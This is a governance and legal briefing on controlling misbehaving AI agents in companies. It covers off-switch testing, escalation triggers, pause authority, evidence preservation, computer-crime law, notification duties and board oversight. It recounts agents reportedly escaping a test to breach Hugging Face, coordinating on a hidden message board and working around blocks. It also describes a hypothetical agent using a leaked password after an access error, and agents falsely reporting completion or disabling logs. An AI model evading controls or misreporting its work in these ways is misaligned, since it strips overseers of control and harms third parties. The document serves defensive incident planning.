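A company can reduce this problem by cutting the agent off from outside, at the network and at each system it uses, so that stopping it does not depend on the agent obeying. The company can also run some tests without warning the engineers. In an isolated copy, it can give the agent an obstacle like Fettle's access error and order the stop while the agent is looking for a way around it.

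Stopping an agent can do harm. If an agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, a colleague may pay the customer again. Brackwater had 140 overdue repairs after three days without Fettle. So besides the evidence Tsipursky demands that the agent stopped, a company needs evidence that people can find the unfinished work and keep the service going by hand. With pumps or other machinery, cutting the power may be more dangerous than holding the last safe setting, and engineers should use a simulator to find out which is safer.

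A test that begins with an order to stop also leaves out the decision to give that order. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alarm and decided that the test could continue, so a faster off switch would have made no difference. A company can include this decision by timing its test from an alert. SANS asks whether anyone would get a call within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The company could send a realistic alert about a harmless test agent at that time. One person who knows about the drill should be available to call it off.

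Suppose the agent stops after 55 minutes. If it took 50 minutes for anybody to give the order to stop it, the company needs to decide who may give that order. If the order came after five minutes, the engineers need to repair the control that stops the agent.

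## Who must be told inside the company and who may stop the agent

A company needs escalation triggers, which are written conditions that oblige staff to tell a named senior person about an agent's behaviour, and a list of who may do what to each agent. Without them, an engineer on call at 2 a.m. would have to decide alone whether to wake somebody and whether she is allowed to stop the agent. Both companies in the July intrusion had signals that could have helped them end it sooner, but nobody acted on them in time.

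### Why the alarms did not lead to action

An OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage more than five weeks later did not know what the team had seen. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident.

The June alert reached people who could investigate it, but they let the test continue. A trigger that only gets someone's attention would not have changed this, so a second person should review a decision to let an agent continue.

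After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and restricted the requests they could make to the package store. Jake Williams, an adviser at IANS, which sells research to security teams, thinks this was far too little. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he calls the lack of additional monitoring negligent. That is harsh, but a company that knows its agents are attacking a system should monitor it more closely.

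OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but weak evidence, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from that incident. The two-and-a-half-hour delay in stopping an agent in September came after OpenAI had published the new deadlines.

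Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but nobody investigated them, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. Companies often file blocked attempts as routine information because they reasonably assume the defence worked, but these agents kept trying until something got through. When the company's software did detect the attack, the alert didn't get anyone's attention. In one case, the agents registered 181 devices with a single key without setting off any alert.

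Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Kaspersky, which sells security products, recommends also raising the priority of blocked attempts automatically when their number jumps.

### Six triggers for agents

IANS advises companies to define when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and suggests thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials and attempts to get around controls. OpenAI is writing similar triggers, which include unauthorised coordination between agents. Neither list mentions false reports of completion, which are more likely to matter to a company whose agents do office work. A deployer could start with these six:

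- Use of a credential outside its purpose: Fettle logs in with a password that a supplier's technician left in a ticket. To detect this, the company needs a record of which agent should use which credential, and where. Kaspersky says that a credential turning up in the wrong place is a reliable sign of trouble and causes few false alarms.
- Contact with an outside system that is not on the agent's approved list: a blocked attempt counts, because the agent may find another way.
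- Action after a refusal: a person or a system says no, and the agent tries to get the same result by another route. Repeating an identical request after a network error doesn't count, or the alarm would go off all day.
- Disabled logging: the agent switches off, deletes or alters a log, or its log goes quiet while it is still working.
- A false report of completion: the agent says it has finished, but the system it was supposed to change shows otherwise. Somebody has to make that comparison, or write a program that makes it for a sample of tasks.
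- Repeated minor breaches: for example, five in seven days, counting all of the company's agents together.

The last trigger is easy to leave out because no single event seems to justify it. SANS notes that the agents' early probes at Hugging Face each fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that its staff had to connect thousands of faint signals from several systems, and that the noise from failed attempts hid the successful one. Counting breaches separately for each agent would also miss a group of agents that each break a rule once.

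None of the six triggers depends on why the agent acted as it did. The engineer only has to decide whether Fettle used the wrong password, not whether it misread its task or an outsider hijacked it.

### From the first signal to the chief executive

Anyone may report a trigger, and so may a monitoring tool. Each report pages the on-call engineer, who looks up the trigger's level in the table below and chooses the higher level if in doubt. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge the page within ten minutes, it goes to the next person on the list, and if that person doesn't answer either, the system pauses the agent. Anyone may raise the level, but only the security lead may lower it, and the lead must write down the reason.

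The accountable executive in the table is the person responsible for the company's AI risk. The deadlines run from the alert or the employee's report. They are suggestions, though the 30-minute deadline at Level 3 matches OpenAI's goal for notifying its staff.

| Level | Trigger | Whom to tell | Within | Who decides | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One blocked attempt to contact an outside system, or one false report of completion that did no harm | Agent owner | One working day | Agent owner | It keeps running while the owner checks its logs |
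| 2 | Use of a credential outside its purpose; action after a refusal; a false report that affects customers; five Level 1 events in seven days | On-call engineer, then agent owner | 15 minutes | On-call engineer | The engineer pauses it and copies its logs |
| 3 | Entry into an outside system without permission; disabled logging; any action after a pause | Security lead, lawyer and accountable executive, who sends the chief executive a message | 30 minutes | Security lead | The engineer pauses it at once, then withdraws its access |
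| 4 | Confirmed harm to people outside the company; several agents misbehaving together; danger to anyone's safety | Chief executive, by telephone | One hour | Accountable executive or a named deputy | Staff shut down every copy and take over its work |

In the Brackwater exercise, the 21:00 alert should count as Level 2, because Fettle may have got around its access error. The discovery at 21:40 that Fettle had entered Pellan's database is Level 3. The chief operating officer was absent, so the deputy would have had until 22:10 to message the chief executive. Sunday's news that the copied records named other customers' staff would justify the telephone call.

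The message at Level 3 needs no reply, so the chief executive can hear about a break-in at a supplier without delaying the response. At Level 4 the caller should explain what the agent did, whether it has stopped, who outside the company is affected and which decision is needed now. The board's own triggers determine whether the directors should also be told that night.

### The dispute over stopping

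Some would let any on-call engineer stop an agent immediately. *When an AI Agent Broke Out of Its Test* (2026), by the law firm Thompson Coburn, supports part of this. It argues that a company has only partial control if its alarms don't quickly reach somebody with the power to act. OpenAI's new rule has a similar effect because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the test.

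Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent that can delete data, since an agent at PocketOS destroyed a live database in nine seconds. A company should probably pause such an agent first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI can also tolerate more pauses than many deployers, because pausing a test mostly delays researchers, whereas pausing a booking agent may leave guests without rooms.

People who want a slower decision worry about outages, lost evidence and alarms that nobody trusts. Suppose a company has 40 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and its monitoring wrongly flags one action in every thousand, which makes 20 false alarms a day. If real misconduct happens once a month, there are about 600 false alarms for each real alarm, and an engineer who is used to dismissing them may well dismiss the real one.

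The company can reduce this problem by choosing signals that are rarely wrong. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, because no legitimate task requires them and agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An agent's use of a fake password is a Level 2 trigger with little room for dispute, so an automatic pause is reasonable. Unusual volumes of work are a much weaker signal, so a person should review them before any pause.

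The company can also estimate in advance what pausing each agent would cost and what its misconduct could cost. If a pause costs $500 in delayed work and the misconduct could cost $50,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of real misconduct is above 1 percent. The estimates will be rough, but they give an engineer on duty at night a better basis for deciding than a guess about how the sales department will react.

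### Pausing, withdrawing access and shutting down

Treating different kinds of stop as separate decisions resolves much of the dispute over who may stop an agent. A pause prevents new actions but leaves the agent's files, memory and credentials in place, and someone can usually reverse it in minutes. Any on-call engineer should be able to pause an agent without permission, and without blame if the alarm was false.

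Withdrawing access means cancelling the agent's credentials and closing its network connections. This can break other services that share them, so the security lead should approve it first. But if the agent keeps acting after being paused, the engineer should cut it off immediately and tell the security lead afterwards.

A full shutdown ends every copy of the agent, removes its scheduled jobs and hands its work to people. It can interrupt the business for days, so the accountable executive or a deputy should approve it. These approvers are defaults, and a company can give engineers more power when stopping an agent would cause little disruption. After its exercise, Brackwater authorised its on-call engineers to shut Fettle down completely, because staff could book urgent repairs by hand. Where an agent controls machinery, the operators on site need authority to switch to manual control before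 they call anyone.

Restarting an agent needs its own approval. OpenAI says it is now naming a responsible person for decisions including restarting, pausing, isolating systems and coordinating notices to affected parties. IANS recommends that the company investigate before restoring an agent's access. The agent owner should not approve a restart alone, because the owner is usually under pressure to resume the work.

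### Saving the logs first

Some agents run on temporary machines that lose their contents when they stop. Cancelling a credential can also lock investigators out of the account that holds the logs. So the usual order is:

1. Pause the agent and leave its machine running.
2. Copy its instructions, model version, prompts, outputs, tool calls, approvals and working files to storage that its credentials cannot open.
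3. Ask whoever runs each system it touched to save that system's logs as well.
4. Write down who made the copies and when, and record a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the file.
5. Withdraw the agent's access.

OpenAI followed roughly this order on 5 July and preserved the package store's storage. The precaution mattered because rebuilding the store later wiped the message board.

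Copying should have a time limit, perhaps ten minutes at Level 3. If the agent is still doing damage after the pause, the engineer should withdraw its access before copying, even if some evidence is lost. A company can mostly avoid this choice by sending every agent's logs to separate storage while the agent is running, so that the engineer can cut the agent off without losing much evidence.

### Agents from vendors and agents without owners

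The procedure assumes the company can see an agent's logs and use its controls. If the agent is part of purchased software, the vendor may hold both. The vendor's staff may also notice the problem first and know no one to contact except the salesperson who handles the account.

In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, the law firm Vorys suggests revising contracts to cover monitoring and notice of incidents. For the table above to work, the contract should give a 24-hour telephone number for each party, a deadline for notice, a right to the agent's logs and the vendor's promise to pause the agent on request. The customer should not depend on that promise. If Ferncliff bought a support agent and the vendor failed to pause it, Ferncliff could still cancel the key that lets the agent into its booking database.

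If an agent has no owner, the procedure fails at Level 1, because nobody receives reports of minor breaches. Such agents may be common. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) describes a discussion among companies' chief lawyers and others, most of whom found it hard to list all their agents. Enthusiastic employees had built some without a formal review, and others were hidden inside vendors' products. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a survey by the software company AvePoint in which one in five organisations could not say whether their employees used unauthorised AI tools.

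The lawyers concluded in their discussion that companies should give an agent authority as carefully as they give a person authority to sign contracts. Each agent would have a named owner, a list of systems it may enter and a point at which it must stop and ask. Until an agent has an owner, the company needs a default, such as sending alerts about it to the security lead, who pauses the agent until a manager accepts responsibility for it in writing. If the agent does essential work, the head of the department that relies on it should become its owner that day.

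### Which executive owns AI risk

Companies differ on which executive should be accountable for AI governance. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of security chiefs by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. In companies with revenue under $1 billion, the security chief most often had primary accountability, at 26 percent. Between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer, at 38 percent, compared with 11 percent for the security chief. At $10 billion and above, it was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22 percent, compared with 7 percent for the security chief, though only 73 people answered for companies of that size. In every group, between 15 and 19 percent said that no single executive was accountable.

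Other surveys seem to contradict this. Infosecurity Magazine's *The CISO's New Liability Problem* cites a report by the software company Splunk in which 96 percent of security chiefs were responsible for AI governance and risk management. TechTarget's *From security to trust* cites another, by the security company HackerOne, in which 84 percent managed AI security. Most likely, the surveys asked different questions, since several executives can be responsible for part of the work but only one can have primary accountability.

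There is a case for giving any of several people the authority to stop the agent. The security chief already has monitoring tools and staff on call. The technology chief's engineers can switch the agent off, but they may have built it and may be reluctant to admit that it failed. The head of the business unit knows which work can wait, but loses money when the agent stops. Lawyers know what the company owes to outsiders and what evidence it will need, but they rarely run an overnight rota or have access to the controls. Morrison Foerster says ownership often combines legal or compliance, security, privacy and the relevant business leader. Such a committee may be suited to writing policy, but it is a poor choice for deciding at midnight whether to stop the agent.

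Security chiefs complain that they take the blame for decisions they don't control. Fastly's *Accountability Without Control Is Breaking Security Leadership* argues that most of them own neither the systems they protect nor the choices that create the risk. In a Fastly survey cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, 73 percent of organisations said the security chief was ultimately accountable for a breach, while 43 percent said ownership was clear and 43 percent said it was not. Fastly sells security services to these people, and its security chief wrote the article, so neither is neutral. But Splunk also found that 78 percent of security chiefs were concerned about personal liability for incidents, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

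TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' view that chief information security officers (CISOs) need authority that matches their accountability. SC Media's *The CISO Doesn't Own the Outcome* argues that more authority would not be enough. It distinguishes between being answerable for a result, doing the work, and having the authority to spend money or block something. Each important decision should have an owner in a named role, because a company can hold a person to a deadline more easily than a committee.

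This approach suits agents because no executive controls everything that can go wrong with one. For Fettle, the head of maintenance would decide whether the agent is worth using and accept the remaining risk in writing. The technology chief would be responsible for its limits and off switch. The security chief would watch it and could withdraw its access without asking maintenance. A lawyer would decide what evidence to keep. The chief operating officer would settle disagreements, and if she overruled the security chief, the record would show her name and reason. The security chief could still be blamed for missing an alarm, but not for a risk someone else accepted.

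In a company of Ferncliff's size, the head of engineering would hold several of these roles and so would judge his own team's agent. Harbor should therefore restart only with the chief executive's approval.

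## Legal exposure and notification when an agent harms someone else

After stopping Fettle, Brackwater would still have to work out what it owes Pellan, whose database the agent entered with a credential that nobody had given to Brackwater. An employee who did this on purpose would probably be committing a crime in the US and in Britain. But no employee did, and computer-crime laws mostly punish people for what they knew or intended, so Brackwater is more likely to be sued or to miss a notification deadline than to be prosecuted.

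### What US computer-crime law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US anti-hacking law. It covers people who enter a computer without authorisation and people who go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can enforce it, and so can victims who suffer enough loss. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by a law firm, gives five things that a victim has to prove. The defendant must have:

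1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. lacked authorisation, or exceeded it
3. obtained information as a result
4. obtained it from a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer on the internet
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

Pellan could prove most of these without much trouble. Fettle copied 4,000 records, and an investigation could easily cost more than $5,000. The "intentionally" element would be harder to prove, because Fettle's entry surprised everyone at Brackwater.

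In a criminal case, the government must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. As of July 2026, the firm knew of no case on criminal liability for hacking that an agent carried out on its own. A White House executive order in June directed the Justice Department to make such activity a priority under existing laws, but created no new offence.

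The firm distinguishes three cases:

- The user orders the hack. A Brackwater manager tells Fettle to get into Pellan's database by any means. The agent is simply the manager's tool, and the law applies much as it would to any other hacking software.
- The user gives vague instructions. The manager tells a capable agent to "get the full service history, whatever it takes". A court might have to decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation.
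- The agent acts unforeseeably. Brackwater asks only for its own records and provides a working account, and Fettle goes looking for a password. The entry may still be of a kind that the Act prohibits, but criminal intent is much harder to prove.

The outcome for vague instructions is uncertain, because foreseeability normally belongs to the law of negligence. A prosecutor would probably rely on wilful blindness, which lets a court treat someone who deliberately avoided the truth as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and negligence were not enough. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Court took the idea from criminal law. On that test, careless instructions alone should not make a company guilty. A company that suspected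 its agent of using other people's passwords and turned off the logs to avoid finding out would be at much greater risk.

### How ignored warnings change the position

Alston & Bird says the analysis could change if an operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls, failed to respond to repeated signs of trouble, or knowingly given the agent too much access. Each of these makes it harder for the operator to claim that a later incident was unexpected.

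Nobody at Brackwater knew on the Saturday night that Fettle would use a password from a ticket, but by Tuesday the investigators had seen a copy do the same in three of ten test runs. If the agent owner had then added a line to Fettle's instructions and switched it back on, and Fettle had entered another supplier's system a month later, Brackwater would already have had test results showing that this might happen. A prosecutor would still have to show more than a known risk, but a civil claim for negligence would be far stronger.

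Showing that the test results never reached the executives might not help a company's defense. US courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so an engineer's unanswered warning can count against the company.

A complaint from the other company is especially important. If Pellan writes that Brackwater's agents may use only the approved account, Brackwater can no longer argue that it misunderstood its permission. Incidents at other companies are weaker evidence because they show what agents can do, not what Brackwater knew about its own. Even so, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

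### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known US case on agents and the CFAA concerns an agent that did what its users asked. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

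On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, vacated that injunction. The court paid close attention to how the assistant works. It sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. It regarded the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation might have made people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

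WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on the question. But the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley points out that they were only predicting who would probably win, based on the evidence available at an early stage. They also left open whether the result would change if the agent were more autonomous or its maker's servers contacted the website directly.

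The case has continued since then:

- On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear it, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw.
- On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.
- On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes it as leaning on contract law and not on hacking law.
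- On 20 November the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*.
- On 1 December the judge cut parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

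So in December 2026 there is no injunction and no final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

The August ruling is less reassuring for deployers than for developers. The court protected Perplexity by treating the customer as the person who accessed Amazon, and when a company deploys an agent, the company is the customer. If Fettle is a tool, Brackwater can't easily argue that Fettle, rather than Brackwater, broke in. Fettle also runs for Brackwater alone and contacts Pellan's systems with no consumer in between. But Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to open Amazon, while nobody at Brackwater wanted Fettle to open Pellan's full database. The ruling therefore helps identify who accessed the computer, but it does not establish that Brackwater did so intentionally.

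Hiring a vendor to run the agent may not remove the company's legal risk. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which Ryanair complained that Booking was collecting data from a part of the airline's website that required a login. The court refused to dismiss the case, holding that a company may be liable if it directs, induces or controls someone else's violation. A jury later found against Booking, but the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved the required $5,000 loss.

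### Civil claims and the autonomy defence

Breach of contract is a more practical claim for a company in Pellan's position because it usually requires no proof of intent. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a data analytics company, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, according to Ropes & Gray. But the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

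Amazon now uses its terms of service against other agents as well. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, and told users that unauthorised agents violate conditions the users had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. A company with a purchasing agent should therefore check the terms of the sites the agent visits, including any rule on identification.

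A California law, AB 316, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants that developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly caused the harm. Alston & Bird note that the law does not affect federal criminal cases.

Under AB 316, Brackwater could not defend itself in a Californian court merely by arguing that Fettle acted independently. The law does not make the company automatically liable, however. Brackwater could still argue that the entry was unforeseeable, that it caused Pellan no loss, or that Pellan was partly at fault because its technician pasted a password into a ticket.

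### The position in Britain

In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for a person to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the Hugging Face intrusion would meet this test, because nobody appears to have intended it. The firm describes a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real-world harm. Section 3 of the Act covers some reckless damage to computers, but only if the person knows the act itself is unauthorised.

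Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the AI. The two firms' views are compatible, since a company can owe compensation without having committed a crime. Both firms wrote within three days of OpenAI's first announcement, before OpenAI published its account of the warnings in May and June. Clyde & Co thought it too early to say whether anyone had broken the law.

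Mishcon de Reya also warn companies about responding to an intrusion outside their own systems. Computer-crime law may not distinguish a defensive entry from a hostile one, so a well-meaning company would have to rely on prosecutors to do so. If a Brackwater engineer logged in to Pellan's database to see what Fettle had seen, he would create a legal risk that Fettle's own entry had not, because he would be acting knowingly.

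### What exercises and logs can prove

Alston & Bird advises companies to keep records because these may show what the company intended, which risks it knew about, which safeguards it had and whether the agent's conduct was foreseeable, though such evidence can help either side.

Suppose Brackwater rehearses the ticket scenario in February 2027 and Fettle does the same thing for real in June. Pellan's lawyers would ask for the exercise report, because it would show that Brackwater's managers had imagined this event four months earlier. The report would also be some of Brackwater's best evidence of care if the company had removed the passwords from its tickets by 1 March. If that repair was still on a list in June, the list would probably count against Brackwater, because it would show that the company knew about the problem and had not fixed it.

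Writing down as little as possible is a poor policy for most companies, although a cautious lawyer might recommend it. Publicity about the Hugging Face intrusion already makes it hard to claim that nobody could imagine an agent doing such things. Deliberately avoiding knowledge is also part of the test for wilful blindness. Pellan has its own logs, so Brackwater's silence would not hide the entry and would leave Brackwater unable to show that no person ordered it. The lawyer would be right, however, to advise against holding an exercise if the company doesn't intend to fix what it finds.

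Records are useful to everyone when they state what happened, as in "Fettle's account opened the supplier's database at 20:31." Someone who writes "we hacked Pellan" is stating a legal conclusion that they probably aren't qualified to draw.

Companies routinely delete old logs, but they must stop deleting relevant records once a lawsuit is reasonably likely, because US courts can penalise a company that loses evidence it should have kept. The Legal 500 discussion left participants with the question of which documents they would need to explain an agent's conduct to a regulator, a court, an insurer or their board, and how many of those they already had.

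### Legal privilege and its limits

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications from its opponents in court. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. Pellan could not normally obtain a lawyer's memo on Brackwater's liability, but it could ask the engineer under oath when Fettle logged in.

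Companies often overestimate how far privilege extends. After the bank Capital One suffered a data breach in 2019, its law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. Mandiant already had a contract for this kind of work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

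A year later, a court in Washington rejected a similar claim by Clark Hill, a law firm, after an attack on its systems. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers, but couldn't show that the business investigation had produced its own findings.

Most tabletop exercises are closer to these business reports than to legal advice, and inviting a lawyer or printing "privileged" on each page does not change their purpose. A claim of privilege is stronger if the lawyer calls the session in order to advise on a legal question, directs the work and limits who receives the results. Even in an exercise held under privilege, as Covington prefers, a facilitator should not promise participants that their words will never be disclosed.

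Producing two documents is safer. The lawyer writes a confidential memo on the company's legal exposure, and the facilitator writes a factual list of repairs, assuming that an opponent will eventually see it. The company will often want to show that list anyway, and it usually can't rely on the helpful part of a privileged report in court while keeping the rest secret.

English law gives routine exercises no more protection. Litigation privilege there covers a document only if litigation was reasonably in prospect and was the main purpose of creating it. Using AI tools adds another risk. Legal 500 notes that courts are already deciding when confidentiality and privilege apply to people's use of AI. A company should ask its lawyer before letting an AI service transcribe a privileged session.

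### Notification deadlines

US federal law does not generally require you to tell another business that your agent has entered its system, though a contract may. The duties in the table mostly protect investors, customers, the public or essential services. The table lists them as of December 2026, with article numbers so that a lawyer can check the current official text.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
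|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Public companies, to investors | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay after discovery | Four business days |
| NIS2, Article 23 (EU) | Mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report one month after the fuller notice |
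| DORA, Article 19 (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classification of a technology incident as major | Four hours, and no more than 24 hours after awareness; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report one month after the update |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical-infrastructure organisations that CISA's final rule covers | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours for an incident and 24 hours for a payment, once the final rule takes effect |
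| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 (EU; Britain has a similar rule) | Organisations that control personal data | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Regulator within 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
| California data-breach law (US) | Businesses that own or license Californians' personal data | Discovery of the breach, or notice of it | Affected residents within 30 days; the attorney general within 15 days after that if more than 500 residents are affected |
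| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident | Immediately, and within 15 days of awareness; ten days for a death; two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Knowledge of a serious incident | Without undue delay, since 2 August 2025 |

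Some of these rules are still changing. CISA had planned to publish the final CIRCIA rule in May 2026, so an infrastructure company should check the agency's website to see whether the duty has begun. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and apply it only to high-risk breaches. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 73 depends, to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once those rules apply, a company that merely uses a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the authorities.

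Some of these rules cover an agent's misconduct in someone else's system more clearly than others. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events on or conducted through a company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. Fettle's raid on Pellan might therefore fall outside Item 1.05, although a listed company could still have to tell investors about serious losses in another way. NIS2 is broader because an incident can be significant if it could cause considerable damage to other people or organisations. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, disrupted infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, and it is debatable whether an incident involving 4,000 maintenance records would qualify.

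The early warning under NIS2 must state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Brackwater would have had to answer this at midnight on Saturday, just as a false lead suggested a hijack. It should say that it doesn't know yet and update its answer in the 72-hour notice.

Telling a victim about an incident can start the victim's own reporting deadline. If both companies were in the EU, Pellan would probably have to report the exposure of its customers' contact details to a data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. Its head of security had confirmed the login by the time she called Brackwater at 17:00 on Sunday, so the deadline would be no later than 17:00 on Wednesday. Brackwater can help Pellan meet it by identifying the affected records.

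Companies should also record when each person learned of the problem, because most of the deadlines depend on it. The internal triggers described earlier will log many of these times automatically. A company can't always delay a deadline by failing to look for a problem. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence.

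### How long disclosure has taken

An AI agent gained access to Medicare, a public health insurance programme, in June 2026. Nobody told the government until 10 September, at least 72 days later. Most legal notification deadlines start when an organisation learns of an event, so the delay does not prove that anyone missed one. But a victim that hasn't heard about an intrusion may not know to replace its credentials or look for copied data.

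Such delays are common among the cases that have become public. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October, covering July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and 12 percent with the exact model and version.

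Manifold benefits if companies worry about rogue agents, and it chose which incidents to include. The ledger also can't include undisclosed incidents, so the real delays may well be longer. The 70 days are counted to public disclosure, and some victims may have been told privately before then. The figure is a rough measure of how long outsiders wait to learn of an incident, and is weak evidence of how often companies break the law.

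Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He accepted that a company may need time to close a weakness before describing it publicly. That is a reason to delay the public account, but not to delay telling the victim. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, similarly suggested that it may be right to contact a product's users before announcing a problem with it.

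A deployer could set itself a 24-hour deadline for telling any organisation whose system its agent has entered, whether or not the law requires it. The first notice can be as short as the message Brackwater left for Pellan on Saturday night.

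## What the board should see and decide

If an agent's misconduct costs a company money, shareholders may sue the directors for failing to prevent it. In the US, such a claim would probably rest on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for major risks and respond to its warnings. The duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, and it matters nationally because most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware.

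### Two ways to breach the duty of oversight

Directors can breach their duty of oversight by utterly failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously failing to monitor it. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin, applies this standard to AI.

The best-known example of the first kind of breach involves Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, although managers had received alarming test results. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let their claim proceed.

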